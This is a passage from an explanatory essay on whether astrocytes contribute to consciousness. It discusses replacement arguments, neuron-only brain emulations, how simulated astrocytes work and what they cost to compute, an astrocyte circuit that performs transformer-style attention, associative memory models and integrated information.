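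Cao mentions astrocytes among the cells that influence synapses, along with chemicals such as nitric oxide, which spread through brain tissue and aren't confined to the connections between neurons. A device would also have to act quickly enough to do the same job. A computer could calculate what the device should do, but simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computing.

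Astrocytes illustrate her point well. A replacement for one would have to absorb potassium and glutamate, make lactate, respond to norepinephrine, release ATP, exchange molecules with its neighbours and move its leaflets towards or away from synapses. A device that did all this in the same space might have to be very much like a living cell.

Cao points out that her argument doesn't contradict Chalmers's principle. He claims that a perfect functional copy would have the same experiences, and she doubts that a perfect copy in another material is possible. Mogensen notes that the principle could hold even if the laws of nature allowed only systems made of "neurons, glia, and the like" to be conscious. Someone could therefore accept the role reading and still expect that only astrocytes, or cells very similar to them, could fill the role. In practice, this view would lead to much the same conclusions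 as the physical reading, but for a different reason.

Peter Godfrey-Smith raises a related doubt in his book *Metazoa* (2020). He thinks the brain's large-scale rhythms and electrical fields may matter alongside the signals that pass from cell to cell. A replacement that copied only the signals might lack those rhythms and fields.

Ned Block goes further in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025). He argues that functionalists have neglected the possibility that consciousness depends on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations, as well as on the computations themselves. Cao questions whether another material could do the job, whereas Block questions whether doing the job would be enough, which is the issue between the role reading and the physical reading. He presents this possibility as a serious alternative, but applying it to astrocytes would still require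 evidence that these mechanisms include theirs.

Cao's doubt is easier to test because researchers can already replace some of what astrocytes do. In slices of hippocampus, for example, added D-serine or adenosine replaced the astrocytes' own supply.

Each of these substitutes replaces only one function, so they are a long way from an artificial astrocyte. Cao is agnostic, or even optimistic, about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, but she has doubts about copying the whole range of things a brain does. If researchers replaced more and more of an astrocyte's functions at once without disturbing the neurons, her doubts would weaken, but Block's would remain because he allows that a copy could do everything the original does and still feel nothing.

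## What neuron-only brain models, emulations and artificial networks would leave out

Network models of the brain generally leave out glia, as Papo and Buldú point out in *Biological detail and graph structure in network neuroscience* (2025). If an astrocyte theory is right, such a model might reproduce everything neurons do and still lack something necessary for experience. Artificial neural networks, whose units imitate neurons only loosely, could lack it too.

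### Simulation, emulation and four possibilities

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs, and an emulation if it also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of detail. They give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

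The "chosen level of detail" could include every neuron and no astrocytes. What would be lost depends on what astrocytes contribute to experience. The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that a computer could have experiences, and lists only what each system would lack because of how it treats astrocytes.

| If astrocytes are | Neuron-only brain model | Emulation that includes astrocytes | Artificial neural network |
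|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant to experience | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| An enabling condition | Nothing, if its neurons behave normally without astrocytes | Nothing | Nothing |
| Part of experience because of their role | The astrocytes' contribution, unless something else in the model does their job | Nothing, if it copies the signals that matter | The astrocytes' contribution, unless some part of the network does their job |
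| Part of experience because of their physical kind | The physical process | The physical process | The physical process |

If astrocytes are an enabling condition for consciousness, a computer model can omit much of what they do in a brain. Real neurons fail unless astrocytes feed them and clear away potassium, but simulated neurons need no fuel, and a programmer can hold their potassium level constant. The model would still need something to regulate its neurons. If real astrocytes weaken certain synapses during arousal and nothing in the model does the same, the model's neurons will fire differently from real ones, and that difference could affect experience.

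Adding simulated astrocytes would supply a missing role but not a missing physical process, because a simulated calcium wave is a series of changing numbers in a computer's memory and no calcium moves. A simulated pocket calculator really does add, but a flight simulator calculates lift without producing any. If experience depends on the role astrocytes play, it is like addition and a simulation could produce it, whereas if it depends on the physical process, it is like lift and a simulation would not.

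Proponents of the physical reading also have to specify which process matters and how narrowly to define it. Robertson emphasises that the astrocyte network has a nearly uniform voltage, but so does a sheet of copper, so he would need a further condition to exclude copper. Pereira's hydro-ionic wave is more specific, because it needs ions and water.

Talking to an emulation wouldn't help decide between these two readings because, as in the replacement argument, it would describe its experiences in the same words under either one.

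### Wiring diagrams and changes of state

The neuroscientist Marc Freeman, whose lab produced one of the 2025 *Science* papers on norepinephrine, argues that wiring diagrams alone can't explain the brain. He told Quanta Magazine that neurons can change their firing patterns dramatically with "zero changes in [neuronal] connectivity". He also estimated that 99 percent of researchers who experiment on neural circuits don't consider what astrocytes might be doing.

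Freeman is right that the same wiring can produce different activity, so a model needs more than wiring. But simulating astrocytes isn't the only way to supply what's missing. In slices of mouse hippocampus, norepinephrine acts through astrocytes to weaken synapses within about 20 seconds. A programmer could write a rule that weakens the model's synapses by the right amount after the same delay, and the simulated neurons would then behave correctly without any astrocytes in the model.

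Such a rule would be enough on the enabling reading, but on the role reading it is harder to say whether the rule does what the astrocytes do. Chalmers's principle requires a match in the fine-grained pattern of causes and effects, which one rule standing in for thousands of astrocytes wouldn't provide. A functionalist with looser standards might still accept it.

Neuron-only models have also had notable successes, especially with the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 emulation report, and his colleagues simulated the central brain of an adult fly from a wiring diagram of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Every simulated neuron worked the same way, adding up its inputs, letting the total leak away over time, and firing when the total reached a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons set the strength of their connection, and the sending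 neuron's transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited the receiving neuron.

When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons would trigger feeding movements, and the team confirmed this by activating neurons with light in real flies. In the same year, Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

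These results show that wiring alone can explain a lot of what neurons do. But tasting sugar and detecting motion are quick responses, and the best evidence for astrocyte regulation concerns slower changes, such as arousal and giving up. Shiu's simulated neurons were silent until something activated them, and the model did not include neuromodulators or hunger. In living fly larvae, chemical relatives of norepinephrine silence certain neurons through astrocytes. A model could therefore predict how a fly responds to sugar in one state but not how that response changes when the fly is startled. The fly may also be unusually easy to model without glia, because they make up only about 10 to 15 percent of the cells in its brain.

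A neuron-only model that predicted every impulse would show that the neurons' activity can be calculated without astrocytes, but it would not refute the view that experience physically depends on them. Robertson thinks that experience happens in the astrocytes that receive this activity, so he could accept the calculation and still deny that the model experiences anything.

### How to simulate an astrocyte

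Researchers have simulated small groups of neurons and astrocytes for about two decades. In *Modeling neuron-astrocyte interactions in neural networks using distributed simulation*, Jiang, Aćimović and colleagues (2025) describe code that can simulate networks of up to a million cells. They added it to NEST, a free program that many laboratories use to simulate networks of neurons.

Each simulated astrocyte has three quantities that change over time. They are its calcium concentration, its concentration of the messenger IP3, and the fraction of its IP3 receptors that high calcium has not yet closed, written *h*. The calculation has four steps:

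1. An impulse from a neuron raises the astrocyte's IP3 by a fixed amount. The IP3 then drifts back to its resting level, [IP3]₀, at a speed that depends on a time constant τ: d[IP3]/dt = ([IP3]₀ − [IP3])/τ + Δ × (arriving impulses).
2. Calcium flows out of the internal store through the IP3 receptors, a pump returns it, and a little leaks out: d[Ca]/dt = channel flow − pump + leak + noise.
3. The channel flow is proportional to m³n³h³, multiplied by the difference between the calcium concentration in the store and outside it. The quantity *m* rises with IP3 and *n* rises with calcium, so release feeds itself. As calcium stays high, *h* falls and the release ends.
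4. Once calcium passes a threshold, the astrocyte sends a slow inward current to its partner neurons, which add it to their ordinary synaptic input. The current grows with the logarithm of the excess calcium, so an excess of 100 nanomolar produces only twice as much current as an excess of 10.

The program also assigns astrocytes to synapses. When it creates an excitatory connection between two neurons, it adds an astrocyte to the pair with a probability that the user sets. Inhibitory synapses get no astrocyte.

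In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, neurons that shared an astrocyte tended to fire synchronously. This happened when the synapses between neurons were switched off, which matches experiments on brain tissue. It also happened when the synapses worked normally, whether the network fired irregularly or in bursts. Strengthening the signals from neurons to astrocytes could move the whole network from irregular firing into bursts. In a more realistic version, most neurons belonged to the territories of several astrocytes, and neurons that shared a territory still fired more synchronously than the network as a whole.

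The simulation's main weakness is that it relies on the slow inward current, one of the disputed signals. It shows what would follow if astrocytes send such currents, but can't show that they do. It also leaves out the best-supported signal, the release of ATP in response to norepinephrine.

Each simulated astrocyte is also a single point with one calcium concentration, whereas most calcium activity in a real astrocyte occurs separately in its fine branches. The equations include no gap junctions, so the simulated astrocytes don't form a network. If Robertson or Pereira is right on the role reading, the code leaves out the part that matters most for consciousness.

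Other models do include gap junctions, and the field is growing. Marja-Leena Linne, a co-author of Jiang's, discusses what she calls computational glioscience in *What do astrocytes do, and how can they be modeled?* (The Transmitter, 2026).

### What the emulation reports say about glia

The philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the first detailed plan for emulating a human brain in their 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They noted that calcium waves in glia affect nearby neurons and that glia might process information together with them. If this processing turned out to be important and fine-grained, they wrote, an emulation would have to include glia in the same way as neurons, which would increase its storage needs at least tenfold. They added that glial calcium changes over seconds, so an emulation could update it less often than it updates neurons.

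Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues listed glia among the features whose importance for brain function "remains poorly understood", along with gap junctions, neuromodulators and specific proteins. They concentrated on the ingredients researchers most often consider necessary, which are the electrical activity of single neurons, the connections between them, and molecular information that distinguishes types of cells and synapses. They regarded the choice of ingredients as an empirical matter and set aside questions about consciousness.

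A reply to a reader's question beneath an article about emulation on the Asimov Press website says more bluntly that "basically no computational brain models simulate glia cells" and that data on glia are even scarcer than data on neurons. Simulations like Jiang's are exceptions to the first claim, but it is a fair description of models that reconstruct a particular animal's brain.

The shortage of data may be the harder problem. To map a brain's connections, researchers cut it into extremely thin slices and image them with an electron microscope. The images show the membranes of both astrocytes and neurons, so in principle one brain could yield both maps. But the images contain little molecular information. De Ceglia and colleagues found that only some astrocytes release glutamate, and a cell's outline doesn't show whether it does. A map of neurons also misses the long-range astrocyte networks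 that Cooper's team traced through mouse brains. One person quoted by The Transmitter compares these networks to a second connectome, or wiring diagram, layered over the first.

Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals, collecting detailed data on activity, structure and molecules from the same individuals, and finding out which details an accurate emulation needs. One of their main examples, the larval zebrafish, offers an unusually clear test for glia because it relies on astroglia to give up futile swimming. An emulation with only neurons should keep swimming for longer than a real fish, unless its builders add something that does the astroglia's job. If it gave up at the normal time without that addition, the case for including glia would be weaker.

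### How much computing astrocytes would add

The cost of including astrocytes depends on how finely an emulation has to represent them. A rough estimate for a human brain needs several assumptions:

- The brain has 86 billion neurons, the usual figure.
- It has 34 to 68 billion astrocytes. This is Khakh's 20 to 40 percent of all brain cells, applied to a total of 170 billion. The upper end is probably too high, since it exceeds one estimate for glia of all types.
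- Each neuron has 7,000 synapses, a commonly quoted round number, which gives about 600 trillion in total.
- Each neuron fires once a second on average.
- The computer updates each neuron every tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second.
- Every synapse has an astrocyte partner, and only one, because astrocyte territories overlap little.
- Updating a cell costs the same as delivering one impulse to a neuron or an astrocyte. Jiang's astrocytes have only three changing quantities, so they should cost no more to update than his team's neurons.

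Neurons alone would then need 860 trillion updates and 600 trillion impulse deliveries a second. The table shows what happens when astrocytes join them.

| What the computer simulates | Operations per second | Compared with neurons alone |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and their synapses | 1,460 trillion | 1 |
| The same, with each astrocyte as a single unit, updated as often as a neuron | 2,400 to 2,740 trillion | 1.6 to 1.9 times |
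| The same, with each astrocyte as a single unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | About 2,070 trillion | 1.4 times |
| The same, with a separate calcium level at every synapse, updated every 10 milliseconds | About 62,000 trillion | Roughly 40 times |

Adding astrocytes like Jiang's would therefore less than double the computation, which would be manageable for anyone who could already simulate the neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large computer clusters have run simplified simulations close to the scale of a human brain.

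Simulating astrocytes takes far more computation if their fine branches work independently, because the computer then has to track hundreds of trillions of separate places. The computation would fall to about 26 times the neuron-only figure if only 60 percent of synapses had an astrocyte branch around them, the upper estimate for the hippocampus. Updating the branches less often would also reduce it, but some respond about 120 milliseconds after neurons, and updating them only once a second would miss this.

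Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the speed of communication between chips limit simulations of mammalian brains before processing speed does. Storing one four-byte calcium value for each of 600 trillion synapses would take 2.4 petabytes, not counting IP3 or any connections between branches.

These figures cover only calcium signals. An emulation that also tracked potassium, lactate, ATP and the movement of astrocyte branches would need more computing resources, and nobody knows how much of this detail affects what neurons do.

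### An astrocyte that carries out attention

The astrocyte theories have a less obvious implication for artificial networks. Most large language models are transformers, networks that rely on an operation called attention. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates three lists of numbers for each one, called a query, a key and a value. To process a token, it scores that token's query against the key of every token in the passage. It then converts the scores into proportions and mixes the values in those proportions.

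A transformer turns scores into shares of attention in two steps. In "the tomato fell because it was ripe", for example, the word "it" might give "tomato" a score of 2 and "fell" a score of 0, leaving aside the other words. The transformer first raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 1. It then divides each result by their sum, 8.39, so "tomato" gets 88 percent of the attention and "fell" 12 percent.

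The division is hard to explain in terms of ordinary synapses. A synapse responds to the two neurons it joins, but the sum depends on every token in the passage. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, designed a circuit in which an astrocyte supplies it:

1. In the writing phase, tokens enter one at a time. Synapses between neurons that are active together grow stronger, which stores each token's value along with its key. The connections from neurons to the astrocyte also grow stronger, so the astrocyte builds up a running total of the keys.
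2. In the reading phase, a query enters the circuit. Each astrocyte branch responds to the neuron beside it, and calcium then evens out among the branches. They all end up with the same level, which is proportional to the sum that the transformer divides by.
3. Each branch divides the strength of its synapse by this level. The output neurons then produce approximately what the transformer's attention step would have produced.

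The result is approximate because the neurons' responses only imitate the exponential calculation. The error shrinks as the circuit's middle layer gets more neurons, and the outputs become very similar when that layer has five to ten times as many neurons as there are numbers in the list representing each token. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov also copied settings from a small language model called ALBERT, fed the circuit 200 words of text, and compared the astrocyte's responses with the sums that ALBERT calculates. With enough neurons, the two matched closely, and the same was true for a transformer that processes images.

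It is much less clear that brains work this way. The writing phase needs connections between neurons and astrocytes to change as each word arrives, which for a reader means several times a second. Nobody has observed these connections changing in less than a second, though the paper suggests that the limits of calcium imaging could be the reason. The paper also describes a circuit that does the same job without astrocytes, in which an inhibitory neuron performs the division. It favors the astrocyte version because researchers disagree about whether inhibition can divide in this way, and because a slow cell is a natural place to store words as they accumulate.

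In one proposed test of the hypothesis, researchers would train a transformer and an animal on the same memory task and measure how closely the transformer's activity resembles activity in the animal's hippocampus. They would then silence the astrocytes there. If the resemblance stayed the same, that would count against the hypothesis.

For the role reading, the circuit matters even if brains don't use it, because it is a specific example of a job an astrocyte could do. A transformer already does that job with an ordinary division. If astrocytes contributed to experience by doing this job, a language model would have that contribution without any simulated astrocytes.

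Robertson has particular reason to take this seriously because his binding argument requires the astrocyte network to bring together information from many places, and attention in transformers does that with tokens. Under the role reading, he would have to accept that transformers do a version of the same thing, or describe a further job that astrocytes do and transformers don't. He could avoid the problem by adopting the physical reading, but then his binding argument would no longer explain why astrocytes matter.

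This gives little reason to think that transformers have experiences. On the role reading, astrocytes contribute something, but a system could have one contribution and lack all the others. The astrocytes that Chen and Lefton studied also did something different, adjusting neurons to the animal's state. A language model's connections normally stay fixed while people use it. Earlier text can change how the model responds to later text, but the model has no obvious counterpart to a slowly changing chemical state.

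Gong and colleagues put their slow simulated astrocytes into a network that, like a gambler facing several slot machines, had to choose repeatedly among options whose unknown payoffs changed from time to time. The network learned far more reliably than one in which everything changed at the same speed, and it also beat standard algorithms for the task. A programmer could add the same slow variable without calling it an astrocyte, and if only the role astrocytes play matters, the name would make no difference.

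### Storing memories between synapses

An associative memory recovers a complete pattern from part of it, as when a few notes bring back a whole song. The best-known model of this is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns in the connections between neurons. The number of patterns it can hold grows in proportion to the number of neurons, *N*. *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025) presents a model in which an astrocyte increases the number of patterns that can be stored.

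The model has *N* neurons, a synapse between every pair, and an astrocyte branch around every synapse. Calcium or another molecule moves between the branches, and the network stores memories in how easily it moves from each branch to each of the others. The network can hold about N³ patterns with about N² working parts, counting neurons, synapses and branches, so the number of patterns per part grows in proportion to *N*.

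A simulated network stored 25 small images. When tested with four of them, it settled on the correct one each time. Another version learned to fill in photographs with about 40 percent of the picture hidden. This version dropped the strict symmetry between connections that the mathematics requires, which matters because real cells are unlikely to have such symmetry.

The increase in capacity depends partly on what one counts. N³ patterns of N numbers each come to N⁴ numbers, and the neuron-astrocyte network needs roughly N⁴ connections between branches to store them. A Hopfield network stores about N² numbers in N² synapses, so the two store about the same amount per connection. By the paper's formula, each branch needs about K/N connections to other branches to store *K* memories. A network of 10,000 neurons could store 10,000 memories with no communication between branches, but a million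 memories would require about 100 connections per branch. Nobody knows whether real astrocyte branches communicate in such detail.

The 2023 preprint of *Neuron-Astrocyte Associative Memory*, by Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, predicts that blocking calcium movement inside astrocytes would significantly impair recall. Results from mice without IP3R2 are mixed. These mice found a hidden platform as quickly as other mice, but António Pinto-Duarte, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues reported in 2019 that they have trouble with older memories. Neither result directly tests the prediction, because removing IP3R2 stops most large calcium releases but doesn't prevent calcium from moving between an astrocyte's branches.

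The mathematics also bears on whether a neuron-only model can do the same job. The authors show that one can remove the synapses and astrocyte branches from the equations and obtain a description of the neurons alone:

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σ Tᵢⱼₖₗ φⱼφₖφₗ

*x* is a neuron's voltage, φ is its firing rate, and *T* stores the memories. Each term in the sum multiplies three firing rates together, as if a single synapse joined four neurons, whereas each term in a standard network contains the firing rate of only one other neuron. The neuron-only equation settles on exactly the same memories as the full model. Real synapses join two neurons, so a brain might need astrocytes to combine the three firing rates, but a computer can multiply them directly.

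On the role reading, whether the shorter equation is enough again depends on how finely the role is defined. The two versions reach the same final states but can differ in the route and the time they take. If experience depends on the process of remembering as well as the resulting memory, removing the astrocytes from the equations could remove something that matters to experience.

Neurons may not need astrocytes to store many memories. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) describes a network without astrocytes whose capacity grows exponentially with the number of extra neurons that help store the patterns. Each extra neuron can take part in many memories.

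### Simulated astrocytes and integrated information

In *Astrocyte-induced positive integrated information in neuroglial ensembles*, Kanakov, Gordleeva and colleagues (2018) used a simulation to test whether astrocytes raise integrated information, the quantity at the centre of Tononi's theory of consciousness.

Their version of the measure is based on how well a system's present state predicts its state a moment later. They calculate this for the whole system, then for each of two parts separately. The difference is positive if the whole predicts its future better than the two parts do combined. They repeat this for every way of dividing the system in two and use the division that makes the parts look most independent, after adjusting for the parts' size.

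The network had six neurons and a small grid of six astrocytes, in which calcium and IP3 could pass between neighbours. Whenever an astrocyte's calcium rose above a threshold, it strengthened the synapses of one neuron. The researchers tested the network with a random third of the possible connections between neurons, and with all of them. They gave the neurons random input and recorded which ones fired in each tenth or fifth of a second, over runs of 500,000 simulated seconds.

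In the random network, integrated information was much higher when astrocytes influenced the synapses, but it was slightly positive even without them, so they weren't strictly necessary for integration. In the fully connected network, integrated information was negative until the random input became frequent enough. A negative value can arise when neurons fire in near-perfect unison, because each part then predicts the same thing and the calculation counts that prediction twice.

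Kanakov and colleagues explain the increase in the fully connected network this way: the neurons fire independently most of the time, but occasionally the astrocytes strengthen the synapses enough for all the neurons to burst together. The researchers showed mathematically that this pattern can produce positive integrated information whatever causes the bursts, so any slow process that made the neurons burst together could replace the astrocytes, including one inside the neurons.

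The simulation is also a long way from the theory of consciousness that inspired it. It has only six neurons, and the strength of the astrocytes' influence is an assumption. It uses one of several early definitions of integrated information, and Kanakov and colleagues acknowledge that the quantity's link to consciousness is disputed. They calculated it from the neurons' impulses alone, so the astrocytes influenced the measured system but weren't part of it, which fits the view that astrocytes regulate neurons. Measuring neurons and astrocytes together might give a different result.

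According to Tononi's theory, even a large increase in integrated information within a simulation wouldn't make the computer conscious. The theory applies to a machine's physical parts and how they affect one another, whatever program the machine runs. Tononi and Koch have argued that ordinary digital computers would have very little integrated information even while running a perfect simulation of a human brain. On their view, adding astrocytes to the program would change what it calculates but leave the computer's integrated information about as low as before. A machine whose physical parts influenced one another as neurons and astrocytes do might be different, and it wouldn't have to be made of living cells.
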